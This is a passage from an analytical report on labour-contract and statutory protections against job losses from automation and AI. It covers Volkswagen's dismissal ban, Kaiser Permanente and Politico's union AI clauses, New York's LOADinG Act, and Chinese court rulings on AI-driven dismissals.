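The deal bars operational dismissals until the end of 2030. It also provides for cutting more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by then and reducing annual plant capacity by 734,000 vehicles, according to Volkswagen's *Agreement reached*. The works council said the dispute affected 130,000 employees. Losing 35,000 of them over six years would shrink that workforce by about 5% a year, more than twice the average rate on the West Coast docks between 1958 and 1975. Ordinary retirements are unlikely to be enough, so Volkswagen has to pay people to leave.

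Much of that money comes from the workforce. Volkswagen and IG Metall's *Verhandlungsergebnis* (2024), the text of the settlement, suspends a 5.5% pay rise until January 2031. In 2025 and 2026 the company keeps the savings. From 2027 to 2030 it must use them for early retirement and other voluntary exits, for retraining, and for topping up pay when it cuts hours. The worker and the company must both agree to each exit.

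Someone earning €4,000 a month gives up €220 a month under this deal. If the rise would otherwise have applied from January 2025, the loss adds up to about €15,800 by the end of 2030. The deal also cancelled a one-off payment of €600, and workers lose part of their profit-sharing and holiday pay. A new pay system will cut the total wage bill by 6% from 2027, although current employees keep the difference for a time. Eurofound's *Volkswagen, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024), a factsheet from the European Union's agency for research on working life, says that all the agreed measures will eventually save more than €4 billion a year.

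RTTNews' *Volkswagen On Track With Restructuring Plan; Says 20K Workers Accept Early Exit* reports that about 20,000 Volkswagen employees had agreed to leave voluntarily by the time Gunnar Kilian, then the board member for personnel, spoke to a staff meeting. The company also cut its yearly training places from 1,400 to 600, starting in 2026.

### What the contract forbids

Volkswagen and IG Metall's *Zukunftstarifvertrag* ("future collective agreement", 2025) contains the guarantee. Either side can end the contract with three months' notice, but it cannot end before 31 December 2030. A reopener clause lets either side ask for talks once a quarter if economic conditions change substantially, and call in a conciliation board if the talks fail. The contract does not say that the board can impose a result. Volkswagen can therefore ask for changes, but it has no simple right to leave as it did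 in 2024.

The ban covers union members at Volkswagen AG, the parent company, but not apprentices. It protects their employment but doesn't guarantee that they keep their current job or that their plant stays open, and they must accept a transfer that is reasonable given their skills, pay and home. In a temporary slump, the company and works council can cut the working week to as little as 28 hours. Someone who goes from 35 hours to 28 receives full pay for the first two lost hours, 30% for the next two and 20% for the last three. They therefore earn 31.2 hours' pay, which is 89% of their usual wage for 80% of their usual hours. Volkswagen shares the loss with its workers, whereas Lincoln Electric's hourly workers bear all of it when the company shortens their week. From 2027, however, the pay for lost hours can come out of the Volkswagen workers' own suspended pay rise.

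A separate clause on new technology, including AI-supported systems, bars the company from dismissing affected employees because of such a change. It also requires the company to tell the works council about the likely effect on staffing while there is still time to alter the plan. For now the clause adds little, because the general ban already covers dismissals for any business reason. It could matter more after 2030, because the general ban expires automatically while the technology clause appears to continue until one side gives notice. Volkswagen might then be free to dismiss people because of weak sales but not because of AI, and the two sides would have to argue about which had caused a particular job loss.

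The two sides must begin talks on a successor to the general ban by 1 July 2030. If they don't agree on one, Volkswagen must pay €1 billion to the people it still employs on 1 January 2031. With about 95,000 employees left, that would be roughly €10,500 each, less than the example worker would have given up in suspended pay alone. The €1 billion equals about three months of the savings the company expects from the deal.

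The payment is the same however many people the company dismisses. If Volkswagen dismissed 10,000 people afterwards, it would work out at €100,000 per person, but at only €25,000 if it dismissed 40,000, so it deters small cuts better than large ones. The contract also sets no minimum length for the successor, so a short extension might be enough to avoid paying.

In exchange, the union gave up the shadow wage agreement. At a discount rate of 10%, a single payment of €1 billion costs the company as much as €100 million a year, or about €1,050 a year for each of 95,000 employees. It seems likely from the works council's description that restoring bonuses and breaks would have cost more, which would make the new penalty weaker than the old one. The ban has a firmer end date, but workers have less protection once it expires.

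### Fifty thousand more jobs

In July 2026 employee representatives and the state of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's second-largest shareholder, blocked a new cost-cutting plan on the supervisory board, which oversees management. On 3 September the board unanimously approved a revised version, which will cut another 50,000 jobs worldwide, according to APA's *Einigung bei VW* (2026). That brings the total to 100,000. DW reported that Volkswagen had not said how the cuts would fall across regions, so it is unclear how many will affect workers covered by the German ban.

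The company also said that it could not promise competitive new models for four German plants, Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, once their current work runs out between 2031 and 2034. The union and works council replied that no closure had been decided. These dates may simply follow the life of the current models, but they all fall after the dismissal ban expires. (Neckarsulm belongs to Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, so the ban does not cover it in any case.)

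ntv's *Volkswagen kündigt fast alle Tarifverträge* (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 Volkswagen gave notice on most of its collective agreements, including the master agreement on general working conditions. Under the 2025 contract, ordinary notice could not end the dismissal ban before 2031. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stellenabbau* reported in October that the company had so far cut jobs mainly through partial retirement and severance payments. By early December, Volkswagen appeared to have kept the ban, though it was cutting many more jobs than the two sides had planned when they agreed to it.

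The ban may still become more expensive to keep because many workers close to retirement, who are usually the easiest to persuade to leave, may already have gone. In October Volkswagen said it also wanted to negotiate a transfer company, a separate employer that takes on departing workers for a limited time while they retrain and look for other jobs. Workers normally move to one by agreement, so Volkswagen could use it without formally dismissing anyone. Volkswagen is also asking for pay freezes, longer hours and fewer allowances, according to Autohaus' *Tarifstreit bei VW*. Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Tarifstreit* (2026) reported that Volkswagen wanted a settlement by the end of the year, but the union thought this unrealistic and proposed resuming talks on 7 January.

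Selling a plant is another way to reduce the workforce. Volkswagen plans to end production at Osnabrück in the summer of 2027 and sell the site to Lower Saxony and the investor Aurelius Capital for defence manufacturing. Eurofound says the new owners are expected to keep about 1,400 of the 1,800 jobs until at least the end of 2029, a year before the ban at Volkswagen AG ends.

Volkswagen's workers have a protection that the American workers lacked, because unions and Lower Saxony together hold a majority on the supervisory board. They used it to stop the plan in July. But the September deal will limit the board's influence over key decisions, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* (2026). If that happens, workers will depend more on the contract, as the printers did after 1974.

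### How guarantees end, and who pays

| Guarantee | How it ended or changed | What workers got in return |
|---|---|---|
| New York printers, 1974 | Attrition and retirement bonuses, then rejection in bankruptcy at the Daily News | $2,500 for those who retired early |
| Detroit printers | Buyout offers | $70,000 for those who accepted |
| Boston Globe | Given up in 2009 under threat of closure | A paper that stayed open, with a smaller pay cut than the one imposed |
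| Carmakers' jobs bank, 1984 | Buyouts in 2006, given up in 2008–09 | Up to $140,000 for GM workers who left, and government loans for their employers |
| Volkswagen, 1994 | Ended by notice in 2024 | A new ban until 2030, at the cost of lower pay |
| Volkswagen, 2025 | Still in force in December 2026 | Not applicable |

Unlike P&O Ferries, none of these employers openly broke its obligations, but this doesn't show that employers respect job guarantees. Most of these employers had little reason to break a guarantee because they could lawfully end it or persuade workers to give it up. Volkswagen could give notice, the Daily News could go to a bankruptcy court, and the Globe's owner could threaten to close the paper.

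The cases also come from strong unions with written contracts, because those guarantees leave a record. Employers may have broken informal promises without a lawsuit or a newspaper story, so the pattern is better evidence about negotiated guarantees than about employers' promises in general.

"Renegotiation" also covers very different bargains. Detroit printers could turn down $70,000 and keep their jobs, so those who accepted presumably thought they were better off. Globe employees agreed to end their guarantee too, but they might have lost their jobs if they had refused.

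The threat of collapse is much harder to use when a company is doing well. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI while making record profits cannot plausibly tell them it will close unless they give up a guarantee. But if its rivals automate first and take its customers, it could end up in the Globe's position. A guarantee that covers a single company is more exposed to this risk than one that covers the whole industry.

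At first, shareholders paid for the guarantees, because companies kept paying wages to people with little to do. As the pressure grew, the cost moved to others. Taxpayers lent money to GM and Chrysler, and Volkswagen's remaining workers are paying for their colleagues' early retirement. Young people who would have trained at Volkswagen also lost out, though they had no vote on the deal. The company is cutting its training places from 1,400 to 600 a year, which removes 3,200 places between 2026 and 2029.

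## What do today's union contracts on AI bind employers to?

Volkswagen's contract forbids dismissals for business reasons until the end of 2030. The best-known American contracts on AI bind employers much less tightly. Some require employers to notify the union before installing a new system, others require them to retrain workers or pay those they lay off, and a few reserve particular work for humans.

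*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reports that the UC Berkeley Labor Center has published an extensive list of union clauses on technology. The list shows what unions have won but not how many workers have any protection, because it leaves out contracts without such clauses.

### What a union would have to prove

The weakest clauses require notice and consultation. At the American news company Politico, managers must "give 60 days' notice and engage in good-faith bargaining" before they introduce certain tools, Press Gazette reported. The duty covers AI that substantially affects work or could lead to layoffs, according to The Stand. The union has to show that the company launched such a tool without notice or talks, but not that anybody lost a job. American labour law doesn't require good-faith bargaining to end in agreement, so a company that waits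 and negotiates sincerely may still be able to introduce the tool.

A redeployment clause promises workers another job. In 1999 Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that runs hospitals and sells health insurance, promised to "re-deploy, not lay-off" employees whose positions disappeared. A worker relying on this promise has to show that her position is gone and that Kaiser hasn't offered her a comparable one, but she doesn't normally have to show why the position disappeared.

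Some unions have instead negotiated payments for workers displaced by technology. The 2023 Las Vegas casino contracts of UNITE HERE, which represents hospitality workers, promised $2,000 for each year of service to workers laid off because of new technology. A cook with 15 years' service would receive $30,000. At a 10% discount rate, that one-off payment offsets a saving of only $3,000 a year, so it is more useful as compensation than as a deterrent. To receive it, the cook would also need to show that she was laid off because of technology rather than a poor tourist season.

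A ban on layoffs caused by AI, such as Volkswagen's separate technology clause, raises the same difficulty, except that the worker could lose a job rather than a payment.

The strictest clauses reserve work for people. These are easier to enforce on the East Coast docks, where the union can see whether a crane has an operator, than in writing and acting. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios said that text produced by AI did not count as literary material. A studio therefore couldn't use AI-written drafts to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and it couldn't require a writer to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules that year on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. But a studio that wanted to replace a human with a wholly synthetic performer only had to notify the union and bargain, which is the weakest kind of protection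 even though the human is replaced entirely. Both agreements followed long strikes and ran only until mid-2026, when the unions had to negotiate again.

| Kind of clause | Example | What the union must prove | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Politico | The tool was covered and the company skipped notice or talks | Introduce the tool after bargaining |
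| Redeployment | Kaiser, 1999 | The position went and no comparable job was offered | Abolish the position |
| Severance | Las Vegas casinos, 2023 | Technology caused the layoff | Lay the worker off and pay |
| No layoffs caused by AI | Volkswagen's technology clause | AI caused the dismissal | Shrink by attrition, or dismiss for another reason |
| Work reserved for people | East Coast docks | A machine is doing the reserved work | Employ fewer people on each task |

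### A hundred and fifty hours of talks at Kaiser

Kaiser's 2025 negotiations show how hard it can be to turn a shared wish to involve workers into a duty to do so. About 62,000 of the company's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers, belong to unions in the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kaiser and its unions have run a formal partnership since 1997, so they started with more goodwill and more joint committees than almost any other large American employer and its unions.

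Seventeen union representatives and seventeen managers held six meetings of two or three days each between May and August 2025. Their talks on AI took more than 150 hours. Kochan and colleagues observed the talks, except for the managers' private meetings. Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers, and the terms of access let both comment on a draft of the study, so the researchers weren't complete outsiders. They call the result a "landmark agreement" but openly acknowledge what it leaves out.

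Workers and managers argued mainly over timing. Workers wanted a say from the "inception" of a new technology, meaning when someone decides what problem needs solving. Managers said that technology decisions were confidential, technical and scattered across the company. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, because pilot projects can begin anywhere and nobody could say for certain whether the union had been involved early enough. This practical objection is fair, but it also gives employers a reason to prefer wording they can't easily breach.

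*AI and Technology* (2025), the final text agreed by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, says that employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology. It then lists stages that this "may include", from identifying the problem to evaluating the result. The word "may" would weaken a union's complaint that it had been left out of the first stage. The two sides had also disagreed over whether staff could override an AI system's recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, while the unions worried about other staff. They settled on "the ability to intervene, as appropriate", without specifying who decides what is appropriate.

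A new task force with five members from each side will do most of the work. It will share information about planned systems that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, discuss problems with their introduction, identify training needs and make recommendations, but it can't block or delay a system. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line workers and managers will also suggest uses for AI, but Kaiser isn't obliged to adopt any of them.

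One sentence does clearly require Kaiser to tell the union about any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance. That would include a program that counts a clerk's calls, but might not include one that answers them. The duty applies "per local practice", and disputes go through each local contract's procedure.

Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's opening statement of values does not set "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". The unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Without an inventory, the union members of the task force will depend on managers to tell them which uses of AI there are to discuss. Few of the managers in the talks were responsible for choosing technology, so Kochan and colleagues recommend that the task force include executives who are.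 Its advice would then be more likely to reach the people who make those decisions, though they could still reject it.

The agreement may still influence what Kaiser buys. A manager who learns early that a tool will disrupt a clinic has a reason to change the tool, even if no contract requires it. But this benefit depends on persuading managers, and it is likely to be smallest when a tool is meant to cut staff.

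### The promise that protects the jobs

In August 2025, about a week before the two sides agreed on these terms, hundreds of Kaiser employees rallied in Honolulu for a new contract that would protect them from losing their jobs to AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*. The negotiators hardly discussed job losses. They saw no need to, because a 1999 agreement already dealt with them, and the new text refers to that agreement.

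The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) explains the bargain in terms much like those of the insurer and its clerks. The agreement calls it "unrealistic" to expect employees to improve the way they work if they "redesign themselves out of a job". Kaiser therefore promises to look for a position for a displaced worker with similar hours and shifts, the same pay, a comparable job classification and a reasonable location. If none is free, the worker takes the closest available position and keeps her old rate of pay for a year, or longer if both sides agree, after which she earns the new job's rate. She loses this protection if she turns down a comparable position.

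If Kaiser can't find a worker any job, it must keep her on the payroll for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*. The article reported that the agreement covered 60,000 workers and had no expiry date. A rival union, the California Nurses Association, called the safeguards weak and said Kaiser could move people to jobs more than an hour away. But its representative acknowledged that the year of security was unusually strong and more than his union had.

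A year on the payroll gives a worker time to retrain, but it isn't a large deterrent to replacing her. Suppose a clerk costs $80,000 a year and software could do her work for $10,000. Keeping her for an extra year costs Kaiser $70,000 in lost savings, which it recovers within a year of replacing her. The agreement protects jobs mainly by making redeployment the normal procedure, and that depends on Kaiser having vacancies.

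The agreement also has an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. Its minimum terms do not apply in "extraordinary circumstances", and Kaiser's senior leaders decide when those exist. Examples include severe financial losses, closures and "technological changes which impact job classifications". In such a case, the two sides hold a high-level review to decide what is appropriate.

Managers at Kaiser could have a reason to blame technology for job losses, the reverse of the usual problem with causal clauses, because a large enough technological change might release them from the ordinary terms. The agreement's examples are events that affect many employees, so one chatbot in one clinic probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that did most of the work of every scheduling clerk might. The agreement requires each region to set up an appeal process and a way to break deadlocks, but it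 only suggests using a neutral outsider or a panel with power to decide.

### When electronic records arrived

In the 2000s, Kaiser replaced paper medical records with a system called KP HealthConnect. *Technological Change at Work* (Litwin, 2010) describes a further agreement from April 2005, in which Kaiser extended its existing job and wage protection to changes caused by the new system and paid for union coordinators in every region. The unions promised to help the system succeed and to be flexible about how people worked.

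Thousands of employees saw their old work disappear, according to the Labor Management Partnership's *Decoding the Future*. *Leading Change Together*, by Pruitt and Cohen, follows two people through technological changes at Kaiser. Joann Horton, a medical clerk, was "terrified" when she learned in 2008 that electronic records might eliminate her job. She retrained as a secretary in a home-health department and retired in 2014. Joyce Lee typed up radiologists' dictation until speech-recognition software took over that work. She became a phlebotomist, drawing patients' blood, which she said she had always wanted to do.

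Pruitt and Cohen say that everyone who wanted to stay at Kaiser got a comparable or better position. Both worked for the organisation, and they don't say how many people moved, took a worse shift or left because the alternatives didn't suit them. The result is still impressive if it is even roughly right, because new office technology often displaces workers such as medical clerks and typists.

Growth helped Kaiser, as it had helped on the West Coast docks and in IBM's better years. Kaiser had about 7.4 million health-plan members in 1997 and more than 10.6 million by the time Pruitt and Cohen wrote. A growing hospital system needs people to draw blood and run home-health offices, so Kaiser could use the workers whose old tasks had disappeared.

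Litwin's study also gives some evidence that Kaiser benefited from involving staff. He examined a new appointment-booking program that went live at the same time in 16 clinics in the company's Northwest region. Patients became more satisfied with the length of their booking calls, and the improvement was larger in clinics where staff reported more involvement in introducing the program. All the clinics had the job protection, so the study can't show whether the protection made staff more willing to help.

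Involvement was also less widespread than the 2005 agreement might suggest. Of the 396 booking staff and medical assistants in Litwin's survey, 39% relied on a specially trained colleague in their clinic, and only 15% had made a specific recommendation about using the program effectively. A region could honour every term about coordinators and training while most of its staff had little contact with either. The new task force could have the same difficulty reaching staff.

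### Job cuts under the agreement

Kaiser has cut jobs since then. Workforce's *Kaiser Cutting More Than 1800 Positions in California* (August 2009) reported that Kaiser was eliminating 1,850 positions in the state because of falling enrolment, fewer patients and slowing revenue. Most of the Southern California cuts were to unionised support jobs. Workforce also reported that most of Kaiser's medical centres in the state would have layoffs. This suggests the agreement was less effective in a downturn than during the move to electronic records.

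In a smaller case in 2021, Kaiser gave SEIU-UHW, another of its unions, 60 days' notice that it planned to eliminate 231 positions, mainly in admissions and member services. The union used the 60 days to seek alternatives, such as better early-retirement terms or voluntary severance. Anyone still without a position at the end would get at least a year of protected employment and income. The union told members that in earlier rounds of cuts of similar or larger size, it had several times met its goal that nobody be forced to leave.

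These procedures protect the affected workers better than they protect the positions. Kaiser would have kept its promise if all 231 workers moved or retired on good terms, even though the admissions desks would still have fewer staff.

In October 2025, during the Alliance negotiations, the Los Angeles Daily News' *KP laying off 216 workers, deepening tensions amid nurses' labor talks* (2025) reported another round of layoffs in California. A layoff notice like this doesn't prove a breach, because the 1999 agreement lets Kaiser abolish positions and doesn't cover all of its employees.

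Workers have sometimes enforced the bargain informally. When Kaiser decided to cut or move nurses in Southern California in the mid-2010s, their union reduced its support for the front-line teams until the dispute was settled. This put pressure on Kaiser because it wanted those teams to work.

### Where the AI terms ended up

During the pay talks, Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. Early in 2026, nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii struck for four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues, or five according to Kaiser. During that dispute Kaiser abandoned national bargaining and said it would negotiate with each local union instead. The final pay rise was 21.5%, the figure Kaiser had offered in October. By April, union members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new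 contracts* (2026).

The AI agreement survived, and Kochan and colleagues credit both sides with honouring it. But which contract contains it affects how workers can enforce it. OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in Oregon, told members that pay, benefits and working conditions would move from the old national agreement into their local contracts. It said this would give them "stronger enforcement", because they could file grievances locally when Kaiser broke the terms.

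OFNHP says the terms on workers' voice in AI went into a separate Partnership Addendum, alongside the front-line teams and other joint programmes, and were not part of that move. Kochan and colleagues, however, say the parties added the AI agreement to each local contract. If OFNHP is right, the stronger enforcement it celebrates applies to wages and subcontracting, but not to most of what the negotiators agreed about AI in those 150 hours.

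The Addendum may also end sooner than the local contracts, which run until June 2029. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a March draft of the settlement with unions in Oregon and Hawaii, gives the Addendum an initial term ending on 31 December 2026. After that, it lasts as long as the underlying partnership agreement, unless the two sides choose another period. The draft also calls for the parties to discuss how to "reconstitute" the partnership by the end of 2026, and leaves the outcome open.

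The draft keeps the 1999 job-security agreement "in full force and effect". Workers therefore still have a promise about their jobs that is much firmer than the new promise to consult them, but it has an exception for technological change.

### What happened when Politico broke its contract

Politico's journalists ratified their first contract, which included AI clauses, in 2024. It required notice and bargaining, and it held AI-generated content to the same ethical and editorial standards as human reporting, according to Talking Biz News. The company soon launched two products that the journalists' union, the PEN Guild, said broke these rules.

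An arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had introduced two AI tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One tool, Live Summaries, published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles.

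The union told Press Gazette that the arbitrator found that the summaries appeared high on the homepage without human editing and contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and that the reports included "glaring errors and misinterpretations". NewsGuild said Politico shut both tools down under the remedy, as its members had urged.

The union had an unusually good case. Politico had published the summaries, so anyone could compare them with its style rules, and records showed whether managers had sent a notice. The union didn't have to estimate how many reporters Politico would have employed without the tools, so the ruling doesn't show how an arbitrator would handle that question under a ban on AI layoffs.

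Procedural rules can protect jobs indirectly, because a company that has to withdraw a tool can't use it to replace anyone. But Politico could presumably propose a similar product again, give 60 days' notice, negotiate and have an editor check the output. If one editor could then supervise work that once needed five reporters, the company might comply with these clauses and still employ fewer journalists.

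Enforcement was also slow. The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came about 15 months later, long after the convention and the election. Suppose a publisher used such a tool to replace ten people who each cost $100,000 a year. It would save about $1.25 million in 15 months, before paying for the tool. Unless the arbitrator awarded back pay or damages, the publisher would keep those savings even if it had to shut the tool down.

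The union calls this one of the first major arbitration cases about AI in journalism, according to The Stand. It shows that an arbitrator will enforce an AI clause against an employer that ignores it, and that the remedy can go beyond an apology or an order to hold the talks the employer skipped. Other publishers with similar clauses now have a good reason to give notice.

### Most workers have no such contract

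These contracts help only workers with a union. Unions represent about 11% of American wage and salary workers, and about 7% in the private sector. Finance and insurance, where AI can already do a lot of the routine paperwork, are among the least unionised industries. The clerks whose chief executive promised that AI would support them would probably have no union to get that promise into a contract, and no arbitrator to hear their complaint if it were broken.

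The insurer could copy parts of the Kaiser agreement by asking clerks which problems they want software to solve, training some of them to help the others, and promising to look for vacancies before laying anyone off. Kochan and colleagues think non-union firms could learn from these methods, but doubt that workers' advice will have much influence where they can't act together. The insurer could also end such a programme whenever it became inconvenient, much as Pacific Bell ended its employment policy.

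Union contracts have some influence on workers they don't cover. If the Alliance's objections lead Kaiser to redesign a program, employees outside the Alliance may also use the better version. Sectoral bargaining, in which one contract covers a whole industry, can protect far more people, and the Hollywood agreements come closer to this than most American contracts. But a contract can also push work towards people it doesn't cover. A publisher that has to bargain over AI in a unionised newsroom might find it easier to try an AI tool first at a title without a union.

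## Can governments bind themselves, or other employers?

A statute can protect even workers who have no union to negotiate a collective agreement for them. Governments can apply such laws to private employers and to themselves. They also employ many people to process applications, answer enquiries and check forms, which is work that AI can increasingly do.

### A promise that the promiser can repeal

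A legislature that bans AI layoffs this year can repeal the ban next year. It may not need to, because it also controls the budget. If it cuts a department's funding by 10%, managers will abolish posts to save money, and the workers who lose their jobs will struggle to prove that the department could manage without them only because software had taken over their work.

In other ways, a government is better placed to keep such a promise than a company. A licensing office that keeps its clerks won't lose customers to a rival, so the competitive pressure in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model is largely absent. Government budgets and large purchases are usually public. In many places, civil-service law already limits the reasons for dismissal and sets the order of layoffs.

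A government can also bind itself by signing a contract. The US Constitution restricts a state's power to impair contracts, including its own. A 1982 amendment to New York's public-sector bargaining law keeps most terms of an expired union contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one. Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI* reports that the faculty contract at the City University of New York (CUNY) requires the instructor of every course to hold an instructional staff title. That clause could stay in force longer than a statute on the same subject.

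### What New York bars

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act contains one of the broadest bans on replacing workers with AI. Its current terms, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), cover employees of state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities and community colleges.

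The law contains two main bans. First, an employer's use of AI may not result in "discharge, displacement or loss of position", including a cut in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. Second, the employer may not give an AI system duties that its employees now perform, even if nobody loses pay. AI also may not affect employees' rights under an existing union contract.

The act doesn't specify who enforces these bans or set a penalty for breaking them. *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, predicts that most challenges will go to the Public Employment Relations Board. This state agency decides public-sector labour disputes.

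The act's sponsors introduced it in 2023 as a law on oversight of government AI, and added the job protections only three days before it passed in June 2024. The governor signed it that December and has since signed three rounds of amendments.

| | December 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on displacing employees and transferring existing duties | State agencies | State agencies | Extended to schools and public universities | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |
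| Ban on giving AI future duties of the kind employees ordinarily perform | Enacted | Repealed | Not restored | Not restored |
| Impact assessments and human review of automated decisions | Enacted | Repealed | Partly restored | Repealed |
| Expiry date | None | 1 July 2028 for the job protections | None for the new terms | 1 July 2028 for the new terms too |

The ban on giving AI future duties lasted two months and never took effect. The rules on human review were removed twice before they applied to anyone. The changes came so quickly that in a June 2026 newsletter, the general counsel of the Civil Service Employees Association, a large public-sector union, still described human review and impact assessments as current requirements (CSEA 2026). The job protections survived every round of changes, probably because unions were organised to defend them, but they will lapse in 2028 unless the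 legislature renews them.

### Gaps in the ban, and its first test

The ban on displacement applies only when AI is the cause. For most covered employees outside the universities, the ban is in section 80 of the Civil Service Law, which also sets the order of layoffs when an employer abolishes posts to save money. A county that cuts thirty clerks to balance its budget could argue that it is following the section's older layoff rules and not breaching the newer ban.

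The definition of AI leaves another gap. According to the Manhattan Institute, it covers only systems that directly affect the public and excludes "basic automation", so it might not cover a program that reconciles the county's own invoices. Unions may also find it hard to learn which systems an agency uses. New York Focus found that the state's public inventory of AI leaves out several high-profile programs.

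People disagree about whether the law allows attrition. Union sources told Paul that CUNY and other public employers could still shrink their workforces as people left. The Manhattan Institute replies that the ban on transferring duties rules this out, because an agency can't hand a departing clerk's work to software. The Manhattan Institute's reading fits the text better if other clerks still do the same work. If the departed clerk was the only person doing it and her post has been empty for a year, the employer could argue that no employee "currently" performs it. The law also doesn't prevent an agency from leaving her post vacant and spreading the work among her colleagues.

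In October 2026 CSEA sued on behalf of 911 dispatchers in Onondaga County, around Syracuse, over an AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026). This appears to be the first lawsuit under the law, since an earlier Manhattan Institute search found no formal disputes. The ban on transferring duties favours the union, which needs to show that dispatchers used to take these calls and that software now does, but not that anyone lost a job.

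An earlier dispute shows why the second ban matters. Long Island Press (2025) reported that CSEA filed a complaint with the Public Employment Relations Board in September 2025, accusing the Nassau County prosecutor's office of using AI to undercut its members' overtime pay. The union had to rely on its contract because the state law did not yet cover counties. The ban on displacement would not cover a similar complaint today because it protects only non-overtime hours, but the union could argue that the county had transferred its members' duties.

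### Staff numbers in London and Ottawa

A public employer can keep a promise not to dismiss workers and still cut jobs, as happened on the London Underground. When Boris Johnson ran for mayor in 2008, he promised to keep the Underground's ticket offices open. That promise did not hold. In 2013, with most passengers paying by card or at machines, the city's transport authority announced that it would close them all. It promised to keep staff at every station and make no compulsory redundancies. It kept the promise on redundancies but cut more than 800 station jobs, mostly by paying people to leave. After a strike in January 2017, it agreed to recruit 325 more station staff, less than half the number it had cut.

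Mark Carney's Liberal Party won Canada's April 2025 election on a platform that included a promise to cap the federal public service and not to cut it. In its first budget, that November, the government planned to reduce the public service from about 358,000 employees at the end of March 2025 to about 330,000 by 2028–29, a fall of about 8%, while making more use of AI. Voters cannot take a broken promise like this to a tribunal, and the next general election may be years away.

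London's promise was about ticket machines and payment cards, and neither promise was specifically about AI. But a government that promised in 2026 not to replace its clerks with AI could use the same methods.

### Ontario's unions ask for notice

Ontario's public-sector unions are trying to get AI terms into their contracts. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union, with more than 200,000 members, says it is raising AI in almost all its contract negotiations, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The Canadian Union of Public Employees argues that no single AI clause can protect workers. It advises its local branches to review the whole contract and to use bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing work to AI.

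OPSEU's hospital members can't legally strike, so when talks fail, an arbitration board writes the disputed terms. This is called interest arbitration, whereas the arbitrator in the Politico case interpreted an existing contract. In August 2026 a three-member board set terms for 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. The union had asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board refused, finding that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

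The union failed to win a separate duty of notice, but the board's reasoning could help it if a hospital later introduces an AI scheduling system and claims that the old article applies only to machines. The agreement expires in March 2027, so the union can soon ask for the duty again.

### Why Chinese courts rejected AI as a reason for dismissal

Chinese labour law lists the grounds on which an employer may end a contract. One of them, in Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, is a major change in objective circumstances that makes the contract impossible to perform. Employers have argued that AI is such a change.

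Zhou, a quality-assurance supervisor in Hangzhou, joined a technology company in November 2022 on 25,000 yuan a month. He improved the output of AI systems and filtered out sensitive content until language models took over the work, according to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can’t lay off workers because of AI* (2026). The company tried to move him to a lower-level job, then dismissed him.

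The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a lower court's ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the court reasoned that replacing a job with AI was not a "major change", which typically means something like a merger or a relocation. The court also found that the company had failed to show that the contract had become impossible to perform, and that the alternative job was not a reasonable offer because it came with a substantial pay cut. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the company was not downsizing or in operational difficulty.

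The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a similar earlier case. A company abolished its navigation-products department and dismissed an employee in late 2024, citing Article 40(3). He asked for double the statutory severance pay, the usual compensation for unlawful dismissal. An arbitration committee ruled in his favour, and the company took the dispute to court. Beijing's labour authorities published what appears to be the same case in December 2025 as an example for others. They treated the move to AI as the company's own business choice, whose risks it could not pass on to its staff.

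The Hangzhou court ordered Zhou's employer to pay more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000 (Jungco, 2026, *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*). That is a little over ten months of his salary. At a 10% discount rate, under the condition set out earlier for keeping a promise, the payment offsets a saving of only 26,000 yuan a year, and his salary alone was 300,000. A company that knew it would lose in court could still save money by dismissing him. Chinese law also lets an unlawfully dismissed worker ask for the job back, which would be a stronger deterrent, but a court can award money instead if the contract can no longer continue.

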